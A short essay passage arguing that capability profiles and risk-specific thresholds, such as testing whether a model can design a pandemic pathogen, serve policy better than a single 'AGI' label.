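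For this purpose, a profile is more useful than either a total or the word "AGI". It shows an employer where people will be needed and an engineer what to work on next. It can also show improvement in one area but not another, which is how real models improve. But a profile doesn't give a yes-or-no answer, and some decisions require one, such as whether payments under a contract should stop or whether a law covers a particular system.

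Those decisions don't all need the same threshold, though. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI and that matter for particular reasons. One could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and another could run a cyberattack on a power grid. A government worried about pandemics can test whether a model can design such a pathogen, and set its limit there, without settling whether the model is an AGI.
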